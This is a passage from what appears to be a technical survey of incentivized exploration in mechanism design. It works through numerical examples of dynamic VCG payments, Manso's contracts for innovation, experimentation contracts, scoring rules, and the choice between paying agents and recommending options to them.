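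In a single-object auction like this, the machine goes to the bidder with the highest Gittins index. B's is 0.87 and A's is 0.5, so B gets the machine first. The winner pays (1 − γ)·W₋ᵢ, the value the others lose by waiting one round, and the losers pay nothing. B therefore pays 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 for a round that it expects to be worth 0.4 to it. If B gains 1, it keeps the machine and makes a profit of 0.5 in every later round. If it gains nothing, A takes over and pays nothing, since B no longer values the machine. B's expected profit is −0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 × 5 = 1.7, which equals W − W₋ᵢ = 6.7 − 5.

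B accepts an expected loss of 0.1 in the first round because it will benefit if the trial succeeds. In the ten-agent example, the principal had to pay 0.1 for the same trial because the benefit went to other agents. When the agent who explores also keeps the gains, the principal can charge for the trial.

Suppose that everyone is honest from the next round on. Then, for any choice the principal could make in this round, the agent's total expected profit is the surplus that the whole group gets from that choice, now and later, minus W₋ᵢ. The agent can't change W₋ᵢ, so it wants the principal to make the choice with the most surplus. The principal does this if the agent is honest, so honesty is best. For example, A could keep B from ever using the machine by claiming a value of 0.9. A would then pay 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 a round for a machine worth 0.5 to it, for a total profit of 1. If A is honest,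 B tries the machine, A gets it back for free with probability 0.6, and A's expected profit is 0.6 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.7.

Bergemann and Välimäki call this ex post incentive compatibility. After any history, an agent does best by being honest even if it knows everything the others currently know, so it gains nothing from spying on its rivals or guessing their values. The guarantee is weaker than dominant-strategy truthfulness because it requires the other agents to be honest. Suppose A, whose value is 0.5, reports zero forever after losing one round. A rival with a known value of 0.45 would then gain by claiming 0.6, losing 0.05 in the first round and getting the machine for free afterwards.

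The guarantee also holds only on average over future results. B may lose 0.5 on a machine that turns out to be useless to it, and then wish it had stayed out. In the auctions of Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins, by contrast, an honest agent never regrets taking part, whatever the sequence of clicks. Babaioff and colleagues point out that VCG payments require the principal to maximise expected surplus exactly, which has no meaning without a prior. The dynamic pivot mechanism also assumes that one agent's results reveal nothing about another's value, so it would not fit ten customers trying the same camera, where one customer's experience helps the others predict their own.

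Kakade, Lobel and Nazerzadeh (2010), in *An Optimal Dynamic Mechanism for Multi-Armed Bandit Processes*, adapt the dynamic VCG payments for a principal who wants revenue instead of surplus by replacing each agent's value with an adjusted one. They prove that the result earns the most revenue possible when what the agent knew at the start and what it learns later affect its value separately, for example as two factors multiplied together. In that case the principal loses no revenue by being unable to see what agents learn later. For example, a search engine that can commit to a long-term contract would earn as much without monitoring purchases on its advertisers' websites as it would with monitoring.

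Kandasamy and colleagues, whose version of VCG for sales came up earlier, do not assume a prior. Their agents learn what an outcome is worth to them only by experiencing it, and then report noisy feedback. The principal has to try different outcomes with each agent to estimate its values, and uses the estimates to set VCG prices. They measure the losses of the whole group, the agents and the principal separately, relative to VCG with known values, and prove that the largest of the three must grow at least as fast as T^(2/3) over T rounds. Their method comes close to this rate, but honesty is only approximately best. Agents may still gain by lying, though the average gain per round shrinks towards zero as T grows. The dynamic pivot mechanism makes honesty exactly best in every round, but only if the principal and agents start with the same correct prior.

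## Paying for a trial the principal cannot observe

To compensate an agent for trying a particular option, the principal has to see which option the agent takes. If the principal sees only results, payments can depend only on results, and agents may find it easier to get them without exploring.

### When pay depends only on the reward

Han and colleagues prove that this can make exploration impossible. Suppose every option yields either a prize worth 1 or nothing. One familiar option gives the prize 12% of the time and another gives it 8% of the time. There are also many untried options, each with a 10% chance of being one that always gives the prize and a 90% chance of being one that never does.

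The familiar options succeed 12% and 8% of the time, and the untried option succeeds 10% of the time. Each agent chooses once, and the principal sees only whether the agent got the prize, so it can set just two payments, one for getting the prize and one for not getting it. If the agent is better off with the prize after counting the payments, the 12% option is its best choice. If the principal pays so much for failure that the agent is better off without the prize, the 8% option is best. One of the familiar options is therefore always at least as good for the agent as the untried one. A principal who could see the choice would need to pay only 0.02 to get the agent to try the untried option.

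The argument needs a familiar option on each side of the untried one. Without the 8% option, the principal could get agents to explore by paying more than 1 for a failure, because an untried option fails more often than the 12% option. This would be expensive. The problem doesn't arise in the running example, where the reward reveals the choice.

The proof also relies on each agent producing only one result. An untried option that gives the prize once will give it again, while the 12% option probably won't. The chance of two prizes in a row is 10% with an untried option and 1.4% with the 12% option, so the principal could learn something about the agent's first choice from a second result.

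### Why the contract tolerates early failure

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) works out the cheapest way to base pay on this kind of evidence. In the model, an agent works for two rounds, each ending in success or failure. In each round the agent can use a known method, try a new one, or shirk. The principal sees only the results and can't take money from the agent.

In Manso's numerical case, the known method succeeds 50% of the time and shirking 25%. The new method starts with a 30% chance of success, which rises to 70% after a success and falls to about 13% after a failure. Suppose either method costs the agent 1 per round and shirking costs nothing. Exploring means trying the new method, keeping it if it succeeds and going back to the known method if it fails.

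The principal can get the agent to use the known method by paying 4 per success. Working instead of shirking adds 0.25 to the chance of success, which raises the agent's expected pay by 0.25 × 4 = 1, just enough to cover the cost of working. But no payment per success, however high, gets the agent to explore, because the known method gives one success on average over the two rounds, while exploring gives only 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.86.

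The table compares this ordinary pay with the cheapest contract that makes exploring worthwhile.

| Results | Ordinary pay | Contract for exploring | Chance if the agent explores | Chance with the known method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, success | 8 | 13.33 | 21% | 25% |
| Success, failure | 4 | 0 | 9% | 25% |
| Failure, success | 4 | 4.67 | 35% | 25% |
| Failure, failure | 0 | 0.67 | 35% | 25% |

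An agent who succeeds first and then fails earns nothing, because that sequence is the strongest evidence that the agent used the known method. The principal doesn't reward a first success immediately, since the known method is more likely to produce one. It waits for the second result, and an agent who succeeded with the new method has a 70% chance of succeeding again.

An agent whose first round fails receives 0.67, which favors exploring over the known method because exploring fails 70% of the time and the known method only 50%. But shirking fails 75% of the time, so this payment alone would also encourage shirking. The large reward for two successes discourages this, because an agent who shirks in the first round has at most a 12.5% chance of getting it. A success after a failure earns an extra 4, which gives the agent a reason to keep working.

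With these payments, the agent expects a profit of 2.67 whether it explores, uses the known method twice, or shirks in the first round and then uses the known method. The model assumes the agent breaks the tie by exploring. The principal pays 4.67 on average, compared with 4 for the known method.

The principal doesn't always have to pay for failure. Manso calls exploration radical when a first failure is stronger evidence of exploring than two successes are. Here, compared with using the known method, exploring makes a first failure 1.4 times as likely and two successes 0.84 times as likely. If the new method started at 40% and rose to 90% after a success, these ratios would be 1.2 and 1.44, and the principal would pay nothing for a first failure and put the extra money into the reward for two successes. With the original probabilities, the payment for failure is zero if the new method costs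 the agent less than about 94% of what the known one costs, and it rises to 2.83 if the new method costs 1.2.

An agent that has just succeeded with the new method would expect to earn less by spoiling the success to collect the payment for failure. If it leaves the success alone, it expects another 8.33, after costs, from the second round. If it spoiled the success and kept using the new method, it would expect only 2.47, including the 0.67 paid for failure.

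### Keeping the promise

The contract works only if the principal keeps to it, because an agent who expected the bonus to be cut would not explore. After the agent's first success, a bonus of 2.22 would be enough to keep it working on the new method, so the principal would rather pay that than the 13.33 it promised.

Manso shows that a series of one-round contracts can't get the agent to explore in this case. The reason is similar to Han and colleagues' argument. The new method's 30% chance of success lies between shirking's 25% and the known method's 50%, so an agent who shirks with probability 0.8 and otherwise uses the known method also succeeds 30% of the time, at a fifth of the known method's cost. Trying the new method gives the agent an advantage in the second round, but under one-round contracts this is enough to make the agent explore only if the new method costs less than about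 28% as much as the known one. Paying the agent to use the known method requires no long-term promise.

The threat of dismissal discourages shirking, but it also pushes the agent towards the known method, which is less likely to fail. With the figures in the table, a principal who dismisses the agent after a first failure has to pay 1.67 for that failure instead of 0.67, because the agent loses an expected profit of 1 from the second round. Manso compares this payment with a golden parachute, the severance pay that a company promises its executives. Stock options that can't be used for several years correspond to the reward for two successes.

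The agent also has to find out whether the first trial worked, so that it knows whether to keep the new method. If only the principal can judge this, the principal has to tell the agent.

With only two rounds, the principal in this example would not want to pay for exploration, because it produces fewer successes and costs more. The example is only meant to show how the payments work. Trying the new method lowers the chance of success by 0.2 in the first round and raises the average chance by 0.06 in each later round, so it takes at least four later rounds to make up the lost successes. Manso notes that exploration is also worth more when a whole team can use the discovery.

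The result depends on there being only two outcomes, success and failure. If the new method could produce a bigger success than the known method ever could, the principal might reward that success immediately. Manso expects rewards for failure to be more common in practice, because big early successes are rare. If the principal gets an imperfect signal of which method the agent used, it should pay partly for that signal and partly for results. Ederer and Manso tested a contract of this kind in the laboratory in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation*, and a later section describes what happened.

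### When the agent knows its own ability

In Manso's model the principal knows how good the agent is. *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) studies an agent who knows its own ability better than the principal does. Nobody knows whether the single project is good or bad, and each round the agent secretly works or shirks. A success can come only from working on a good project, so it proves that the agent worked, but a failure could be due to a bad project, low ability or no work. Unlike in Manso's model, the agent can pay the principal.

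Suppose the project has a 50% chance of being good, a round of work costs 0.08, and a success is worth 1 to the principal and ends the project. Only a good project can succeed, with a 40% chance per round for a high-ability agent and 20% for a low-ability agent. Each failure lowers the probability that the project is good, and the agent should stop once the chance of success in the next round is below 0.08. For the low-ability agent, that chance is 10% in the first round, 8.9% in the second and 7.8% in the third, so the agent should stop after two rounds. For the high-ability agent, it is 20%, 15%, 10.6% and then 7.1%, so the agent should stop after three.

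The principal could achieve this if it knew either the agent's ability or its effort. If it knew the ability, it could sell the agent the project for its expected profit and let the agent keep the whole value of a success. If it could see the effort, it could pay 0.08 for each round of work. Halac and colleagues prove that when both are hidden, the high-ability agent still works for the right number of rounds, but the low-ability agent usually stops too early.

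To get the low-ability agent to work in the second round, the principal has to offer a bonus of 0.08/0.089 ≈ 0.9 for a success. A bonus of 0.8 would cover the cost of working in the first round, but an agent who expected 0.9 in the second would wait until then to work. If the agent doesn't discount the future, the bonus therefore has to be 0.9 in both rounds. The low-ability agent then expects a profit of 0.01, which the principal can charge as a fee at the start.

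A high-ability agent could also take this contract. It would succeed more often and make an expected profit of 0.134, so the principal has to offer the high-ability agent at least that much expected profit in its own contract. The principal can reduce this information rent by giving the low-ability agent less time.

| Rounds allowed for the low-ability agent | Bonus for a success | Surplus from a low-ability agent | Rent of a high-ability agent |
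|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.020 | 0.080 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.028 | 0.134 |

A second round adds 0.008 to the surplus from each low-ability agent and 0.054 to the rent of each high-ability one. The principal should allow it only if fewer than about 13% of agents have high ability. If more than 20% do, the principal should not hire low-ability agents at all. Halac, Kartik and Liu (2017) point out in *Clarifications for "Optimal Contracts for Experimentation"* that the high-ability agent's rent is then zero, as in the first row.

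As a result, a larger share of high-ability agents can lead to fewer discoveries. If that share rises from 12% to 15% in this example, the average chance of success falls from 21% to 14%, because low-ability agents get one round instead of two. Halac and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why farmers in developing countries adopt so few new technologies.

The principal also has to keep low-ability agents from taking the contract meant for high-ability agents, which it can do by making that contract risky. If it lets low-ability agents work for one round, it can charge a high-ability agent 0.11 at the start and pay 1 for a success. A low-ability agent would expect a profit of at most 0.028 before the fee, so it would refuse this contract.

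When agents discount the future, the bonuses rise over time. With a discount factor of 0.9, the low-ability agent's bonuses are 0.89 in the first round and 0.90 in the second. They have to rise because the agent becomes more pessimistic, but not so fast that the agent would gain by waiting. An agent who succeeds early has no reason to hide it, because a bonus of 0.90 one round later is worth only 0.81 now. The contract therefore works even if only the agent sees the success at first, as long as the agent can prove it later.

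The principal can achieve the same effect with penalties. Without discounting, it could pay the low-ability agent 0.89 at the start and take back 0.9 if there is no success within two rounds. Halac and colleagues compare this to publishing contracts, in which authors must return their advance if they don't deliver the book. They compare the bonus version to contract farming, in which a company sells seeds to a farmer and promises to buy the crop at set prices.

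A high-ability agent should sometimes stop sooner than a low-ability one, because its failures reveal more. If it succeeded 95% of the time on good projects, a single failure would be enough reason to abandon one. A high-ability agent who took the low-ability contract might then work in some rounds and shirk in others, which makes its rent harder to calculate. For this case, Halac and colleagues find the exact contract only when there is no discounting, but low-ability agents still never work too long.

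### Paying for an honest report

Sometimes a trial produces only information, which the agent has to report. In the running example, the new option has a 0.4 chance of being good. Suppose an agent can find out whether it is good through a private test that costs the agent 0.1, and the principal will learn the truth later. If the principal paid a flat 0.1 for a report, the agent could skip the test and make up a result.

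The principal can instead pay 0.25 for a correct report of "good", 0.167 for a correct report of "bad", and nothing for a wrong report. An agent that guesses expects 0.1 with either answer. An agent that tests is always right and expects 0.2, or 0.1 after the cost of the test, so it gains nothing by guessing. The principal pays twice the cost of the test on average because it can't see whether the agent ran it.

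The agent's choice between the two bets reveals what it believes. In *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules*, Papireddygari and Waggoner (2022) prove that any set of contracts that pays according to the final outcome is equivalent to a proper scoring rule, a payment for forecasts under which an honest forecast earns the most on average. This holds even when the agent also takes a hidden action that affects the outcome. But the principal has to see the outcome whatever the agent reports, which is a problem for exploration because nobody else may ever try a new product that the agent reports is bad.

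*Incentivizing Information Acquisition* (Wu, 2026) considers reports about a quantity that can take any value, such as tomorrow's temperature. The agent secretly chooses how precise its information will be, and more precision costs the agent more. The principal has a fixed budget that it can't use for anything else, and wants the most precise report it can get. Wu studies when it is best to pay the whole budget if the report is within some distance of the truth, and nothing otherwise.

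Suppose the budget is $1,000 and the forecaster's errors follow a normal distribution. A forecast with a standard deviation of one degree costs the forecaster $100, and halving the standard deviation doubles the cost. If the principal pays the full $1,000 for any forecast within half a degree, the forecaster chooses a standard deviation of 0.30 degrees and is paid 90% of the time. If the principal pays only for forecasts within 0.21 degrees, the standard deviation falls to 0.21 and the forecaster is paid 68% of the time. With a limit of 0.1 degrees, payment is so unlikely that the forecaster makes no effort.

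The middle limit is the best possible here. If the forecaster becomes slightly more precise, errors smaller than one standard deviation become more likely and larger ones less likely. Paying for the smaller errors therefore strengthens the incentive to be precise, and paying for the larger ones weakens it. The forecaster also does best by reporting honestly, because an honest report centers the winning range on the values they think most likely.

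Wu gives the exact condition under which a fixed prize of this kind is optimal whatever the cost function for precision. Roughly, among errors that become rarer as precision rises, larger ones must be stronger evidence of low precision. Normal, Laplace, logistic and uniform errors all meet the condition. If it fails, then for at least one ordinary cost function no fixed prize is optimal. A different condition applies if the principal would rather save unspent money, and normal errors meet that one too.

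The principal usually has to see the true value eventually. If it gets only its own private, imperfect measurement, it can compare the agent's report with that measurement instead. Wu proves that a fixed prize is still optimal in this case when the agent's errors are normally distributed and prior beliefs about the value are normal or uniform.

### Paying only for proof

*Brave New Data* (Zou, 2026) removes the need to see the truth by paying for evidence that the agent can show but can't fake. A buyer must choose between two actions, and which is right depends on which of two states is true. A wrong decision costs the buyer 1. An expert has a private estimate of the probability of state 1, which to the buyer is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The expert reports this estimate, then secretly chooses which state to look for evidence of and how hard to search. Searching with effort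 q, between 0 and 1, costs the expert kq²/2 and finds proof with probability q if the chosen state is true. The expert can hide proof but can't invent it.

If the buyer knew the expert's belief, it would pay for proof of the less likely state, because such proof would change its decision. But if the reward depended on the reported belief, experts would misreport it to get paid for proof that is easy to find. Zou shows that the buyer can do no better than to pay only for proof and ignore the reported belief when setting the reward. The buyer still uses the report to decide what to do if no proof arrives.

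| Search cost k | Reward for proof of state 0 | Reward for proof of state 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.088 | 0.088 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.284 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.072 |

When searching is easy, experts look for proof of the state they already think is more likely. This is still useful to the buyer, because experts who are at least 57% confident search with full effort, so if they find nothing, the buyer knows that the other state is true.

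Once k is above about 0.10, the buyer should reward proof of only one state, even though it cares equally about both. Experts who favour the other state then have to look for evidence against their belief. They find such evidence less often, but it changes the decision when they do. At that threshold, switching to this scheme raises the reward from 0.161 to 0.185 but lowers the chance that the buyer has to pay from 73% to 45%.

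When k passes about 0.28, the reward drops sharply. Experts then search so little that finding nothing is weak evidence about the state. At k = 0.4, the search never affects the buyer's decision if the expert thinks state 1 is more than about 52.5% likely. The buyer still has to pay these experts when they find proof, because the same reward gets other experts to search for evidence that would change the buyer's decision.

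## When payments leave the principal better off

Whether a payment that gets an agent to explore is worth making depends on what would happen without it. The agents might not explore at all, or the principal might get them to explore through recommendations or the same flat pay for everyone. In some cases, the principal could choose the options directly.

### Paying against no exploration

Suppose one trial reveals exactly how good an option is. To get an agent to run the trial, the principal pays Δ, the expected reward that the agent gives up by doing so. If each of N later agents gains an average reward of G from the result, the trial raises total reward by NG − Δ.

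The principal may value only part of that increase. A public health service might care about all of it, while a shop might earn only ten cents for every dollar its customers gain. Let α be the share of agents' reward that the principal values. Paying is then better than no exploration if

α(NG − Δ) > Δ.

The left side is what the extra reward is worth to the principal, and the right side is what the principal spends. Solving for the number of later agents gives N > (1 + 1/α)·Δ/G.

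In the running example, Δ is 0.1, G is 0.2 and nine agents follow the first, so total reward rises by 1.7. A principal with α = 1 gains 1.6 after the 0.1 payment, and any principal with α above 1/17, or about 6%, also gains. The table compares this option with a long shot that has a 0.1 chance of always paying 1. The long shot needs a payment of 0.4 and gives each later agent an average gain of 0.05.

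| Share of agents' reward the principal values (α) | Later agents needed, 0.4 chance | Later agents needed, 0.1 chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 89 |
| 0.01 | 51 | 809 |

The trial should come early because its value depends on how many agents follow it. With ten agents and α = 0.1, the principal could profitably pay any of the first four to try the 0.4 option, but not the fifth. In the discounted model, γ/(1 − γ) replaces N, and it also equals 9 when γ = 0.9.

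The rule describes average outcomes. In the running example, a principal with α = 1 who pays for the trial ends up 0.6 worse off with probability 0.6 and 4.9 better off with probability 0.4.

Some principals value a dollar the agent receives as much as one of their own. For them the payment is only a transfer, so the condition becomes NG > Δ, which a single later agent satisfies in the running example. In other cases, the agent needs a payment P that is larger than the reward it gives up, and the condition becomes α(NG − Δ) > P. In the example, an agent who cares half as much about money as about reward needs a payment of 0.2, which raises the smallest α at which paying is worthwhile from 6% to 12%.

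G is harder to work out when results are noisy. For example, if the option with an unknown success rate has just failed once, agents expect 1/3 from it and 0.45 from the familiar option, so getting an agent to try it again takes a payment of 0.117. A success, which has probability 1/3, would raise the option's expected reward to 0.5, so each later agent gains at least 1/3 × 0.05 ≈ 0.017 on average. Knowing the success rate exactly would be worth only 0.055 to each agent. A principal with α = 1 should therefore pay for the trial if at least 15 agents will follow and shouldn't if fewer than five will. For numbers in between, it has to work out how much later agents would learn without being paid.

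G must also be measured against what agents would have learned without payment. If their tastes differ enough for every option to attract someone, G may be close to zero. But Slivkins shows that when the options' values are independent and each could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, unpaid agents who see all past results lose, on average, at least a fixed amount per round compared with always choosing the best option. A principal could halve that loss by buying enough trials at the start, at a cost that doesn't depend on how many agents come later. With enough agents, paying is then better than no exploration for any α above zero.

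### The worst case after payments

*Incentivizing exploration* gives a budget frontier that a principal can use before it knows which options it will face. With a budget of b, the principal is guaranteed a reward of 1 − γ + 2√(γb) − b, where both the budget and the reward are shares of OPT. In Cornell University's announcement of the work, Steele describes the formula as a way to calculate how much a principal can pay and still gain overall.

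For a principal who values reward and money equally, subtracting the budget leaves

1 − γ + 2√(γb) − 2b.

The sum of the last two terms is largest when √b = √γ/2, which is a budget of γ/4. The sum is then γ/2, so the guarantee after payments is (1 − γ/2) of OPT, compared with (1 − γ) if the principal pays nothing. The table shows the figures for γ = 0.9.

| Budget (share of OPT) | Guaranteed reward | Guaranteed reward after payments |
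|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.225 | 0.775 | 0.55 |
| 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.10 |

A principal who spends 90% of OPT on payments is guaranteed no more, after subtracting them, than one who pays nothing. With the best choice of payments, the principal is guaranteed at least half of OPT after payments, however close γ is to 1.

A principal who values only a share α of the reward should spend less. Its best budget is γα²/(1 + α)² of OPT, which guarantees it, after payments, a fraction 1 − γ/(1 + α) of the value it places on OPT. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, it should spend 0.7% of OPT, which raises the guarantee from 10% of that value to only 18%.

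The 10% and 55% figures come from different versions of Diamonds in the Rough, so the increase doesn't mean that paying would add 45 points in any particular problem. The 10% comes from a version where the long shots look almost as good as the safe option (B just below 1), and tiny payments would recover almost all of the lost reward. The 55% comes from B = 2/11, where unpaid agents already earn 55% of OPT and each unit of money buys exactly one unit of reward, so paying neither helps nor hurts.

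If B is lower still, the payments cost more than the reward they add. The time-expanded policy of Han and colleagues avoids such payments without a separate check. For λ = 1, it uses a discount factor of 0.82 instead of 0.9, so the long shots are worth trying only if B is above 2/11.

### Paying against recommending

Recommendations cost no money, so payments have to produce enough extra reward to cover their cost. The table gives the total expected reward of ten agents in two problems from earlier sections. In both, the new option has a 0.4 chance of always giving a reward of 1 and otherwise always gives 0.

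| Method | Familiar option always pays 0.5 | Familiar option equally likely to pay anything from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Results public, no payment | 5.00 | 6.10 |
| Recommendation only | 5.00 | 6.49 |
| Pay the first agent 0.1 | 6.60 after the payment | 6.60 after the payment |
| Direct control | 6.70 | 6.70 |

In the first problem, the principal has to pay, because the familiar option can never disappoint and recommendations therefore can't work.

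In the second problem, payment is optional. Compared with recommendations, it raises total reward by 0.21 and costs 0.1, so it is better only for a principal with α above about 0.48. This advantage doesn't depend on how many agents arrive, because both methods find the better option within the first three agents.

If the familiar option is very unlikely to disappoint, recommendations work but can be slow. In the earlier example with a 0.1% chance that it always yields 0, the principal hides one trial among 250 agents. On average, about 125 agents choose before the trial, and each loses 0.2 compared with knowing the better option, or about 25 in total. A payment of 0.1 gets the first agent to do the same trial.

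The principal could narrow this gap by raising the chance of a trial with each new agent, much as Sellke and Slivkins's algorithm does in each phase. With the exact prior, this chance roughly triples each time, and the trial happens no later than the seventh agent. But the scheme then works only if agents take a one-in-a-thousand doubt seriously, while an agent who is offered a payment of 0.1 only has to compare two expected rewards.

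Payments can also get agents to try an option that would take thousands of agents to reach through recommendations, but those trials are often not worth buying. Sellke and Slivkins's lower limit on the number of agents that recommendations need is roughly Δ/G, where Δ is how far the option is behind at the start and G is the average gain to an agent who knows both options' values. The same ratio appears in the break-even rule. In their example of two well-known options with success rates of about 60% and 40%, Δ is 0.2 and the limit is about 4,000 agents, so G is only about 0.00005. The principal could buy a trial immediately for 0.2, but overturning such strong beliefs might take a hundred trials, each costing 0.4 in payments and lost reward. With α = 1, this pays off only if at least about 800,000 agents follow.

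The exponential delay in linear models mentioned earlier comes from an example in *Incentivizing Exploration with Linear Contexts and Combinatorial Actions* (Sellke, 2023). Each option is a list of d numbers, and the slow part is exploring the last number. With d = 100, the options that reveal it can earn at most 0.01, while the option that looks best at the start is expected to earn 0.12. Agents would almost never want an option that such a trial could discover. The principal might still want the result, because the proof that later recommendations will work requires data in every direction.

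### Paying only for the first results

A principal can pay for the initial trials and then rely on recommendations. Once the principal has enough private results, Thompson sampling gives recommendations that agents want to follow, so payments can stop. Sellke points out that total payments therefore don't have to grow with the number of agents.

When all results are public, the principal must pay again for each new trial of an option that looks worse, so total payments can keep growing with the number of agents, as in Wang and Huang's model.

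The principal can also pay less by keeping results private. Suppose the options in the second column of the table gave noisy rewards with the same average values. By Sellke and Slivkins's formula, ignoring its constant, the principal needs about 23 results for each option before agents will follow Thompson sampling without payment. If it fixes the schedule of trials in advance, an agent asked to try the new option learns nothing from the request, so a payment of 0.1 is still enough. The principal pays about 2.3 in total, no matter how many agents come later. If results were public, the required payment would rise after every failure.

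A fixed total can still be large. In Sellke's linear model, the number of trials to buy grows roughly as d⁴, where d is the number of features. With ten features, d⁴ is 10,000, before counting constants and factors that depend on the shape of the problem. If the principal chooses the initial trials based on earlier results instead of fixing them in advance, the proven requirement also grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

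*Incentivized Exploration via Filtered Posterior Sampling* (Kalvit, Slivkins and Gur, 2024) extends the approach to agents with private tastes and to options whose values are related. The amount of initial data still doesn't depend on the number of agents, and the principal can pay for it. The guarantee relies only on this initial data, so it holds even if some later agents ignore the recommendations, and agents don't have to assume that everyone before them complied.

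*Incentivizing Participation in Clinical Trials* (Li and Slivkins, 2022) applies the idea to patients, who usually don't know which treatment they receive. The organisers want to assign treatments at random to measure each one accurately, but patients would rather have the treatment that looks best and may refuse to join. The organisers first get private information from a small warm-up group, possibly of paid volunteers. In the main stage, they give some patients the treatment that did better in the warm-up and assign the rest at random.

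Suppose patients outside the trial would get a familiar treatment worth 0.5, and the new one is worth 0.4 on average. A purely random assignment is worth 0.45, so nobody joins. If the warm-up showed which treatment was better, a patient who got that treatment would expect 0.7, as in the running example. The organisers could then assign 80% of patients at random and give the rest the better treatment, which makes joining worth 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.5. Joining is then at least as good as staying out, because patients outside the trial can't use the warm-up results. The same warm-up group is enough for any number of later patients, and the mean squared error of the estimates falls in inverse proportion to that number.

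### Objections to paying

Kalvit and colleagues say payments are often "infeasible, impractical, or unethical". The two objections raised earlier, selection bias and harm that money can't undo, also affect the break-even rule.

If payment attracts people who differ from later agents, and their results apply to only a share s of those agents, the rule becomes α(sNG − Δ) > Δ. In the running example with α = 0.1, s must exceed 61%. *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* notes that badges, leaderboards and reliance on people who enjoy trying new things cause the same selection bias. Statisticians have well-developed methods for reducing it, but recommendations avoid much of it by giving ordinary agents a reason to explore.

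The warm-up design limits this problem because Li and Slivkins calculate their estimates only from the main stage, which excludes the paid volunteers' results. The volunteers still influence which treatment the organisers favour, so if they were very unlike other patients, the organisers might favour the wrong treatment, and joining would be worth less than patients thought.

The rule also assumes that some payment Δ makes the agent as well off as before. *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* questions whether a discount can do this even for a bad restaurant meal. If no payment is enough, the principal shouldn't apply the rule.

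Recommendations have an ethical drawback because they work by withholding results that would have helped early agents. With a compensating payment, the agent can see what the principal is asking for and, given everything known at the time, expects to do as well as with the favourite option.

### Flat, posted and competitive prices

When each agent's cost is private, the principal also has to decide how to set the payment. Suppose a trial is worth 1 to the principal and each agent's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The simplest method is a flat payment of 1, which every agent accepts, so the principal always gets the trial but gains nothing overall.

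The principal could instead post a lower price p and risk a refusal. A single agent accepts with probability p, so the principal keeps p(1 − p) on average, which is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. With two agents, both refuse with probability (1 − p)², and the best price is 0.42. The principal then has a two-thirds chance of getting the trial and keeps 0.385 on average.

VCG payments can leave the principal better off without a posted price, because the principal keeps the runner-up's surplus. With one agent there is no runner-up, so the principal keeps nothing. With two agents, the principal pays the higher cost, which averages 2/3, and keeps 1/3 on average. With three, it pays the second-lowest cost, which averages 1/2, and keeps 1/2 on average. The table shows the principal's average share under each method.

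| Agents | Flat pay of 1 | Best posted price | VCG | VCG with the best reserve price | All costs known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.385 | 0.333 | 0.417 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.472 | 0.500 | 0.531 | 0.750 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.715 | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.909 |

With three or more agents, competition lowers the payment more effectively than the best posted price does.

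The fifth column follows a result that Myerson published in 1981. With one agent, suppose the principal raises the highest cost it will accept to slightly above c. It gains 1 − c if the agent's cost lies in the added range, but it has to pay slightly more if the agent's cost is below c. If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probability of a cost below c is c, so the change is worthwhile only while 1 − c is larger than c. The principal should therefore refuse any cost above 0.5. This limit is the reserve price, and it stays the same however many agents compete.

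Hiring an agent with cost c effectively costs the principal 2c, including the extra money that agents with lower costs would then receive. Economists call this the virtual cost. If the lowest report is below the reserve price of 0.5, the ordinary VCG rule applies. The agent with the lowest report wins and receives the second-lowest report or 0.5, whichever is smaller. Honesty is still a dominant strategy, as with any spending limit fixed in advance.

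The reserve price increases the principal's share by stopping some worthwhile trials. With two agents, both costs exceed 0.5 a quarter of the time, and no trial takes place. VCG without a reserve creates an average surplus of 0.667, split evenly between the principal and the agents. The reserve lowers the surplus to 0.583, with 0.417 going to the principal and 0.167 to the agents. VCG without a reserve is therefore the right rule for a principal who cares about everyone's surplus, but one who cares only about its own share does better with the reserve.

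Chen, Feng and Zhao use total surplus as their objective because they think of the platform as a planner. They argue that regret based on virtual costs doesn't correspond to any actual loss of welfare, payments or buyer's surplus, because virtual costs include an adjustment for information rents. But regret in total surplus doesn't count what the principal pays, including the flat payment of 1 in each of the roughly 20,800 exploration rounds of their million-round explore-then-commit auction.

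The best reserve price depends on how costs vary, which the principal may not know. If costs were actually spread between 0.5 and 1, a reserve of 0.5 would buy nothing, while VCG with two agents would still leave the principal 0.167. Adding another agent also often helps the principal more than setting the best reserve. In the table, VCG with two agents leaves the principal more than the best reserve with one, and VCG with three more than the best reserve with two.

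Flat pay looks bad in the table because the trial there is worth only as much as the highest possible cost. If the trial is worth 2, as when ten agents in the running example could all use the result, a single agent's virtual cost never exceeds that value, so the principal should accept the agent whatever their cost. The best payment is then a flat 1, which leaves the principal 1. With two agents, VCG leaves the principal 1.33. Flat pay also requires no reports, so agents have nothing to misreport.

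### What direct control would add

A principal who could choose the options itself would earn OPT without paying anyone. In the running example, lacking that control costs the principal only the 0.1 payment, out of 6.7. Under direct control, the agent who runs the trial would lose that 0.1, so part of the principal's saving would come at the agent's expense.

In the worst case, the principal loses much more. With γ = 0.9 and equal weight on reward and money, it can lose up to 45% of OPT after payments. At the best budget, half of this loss is money paid to agents, and the other half is reward lost because the principal has to let agents choose for themselves in some rounds.

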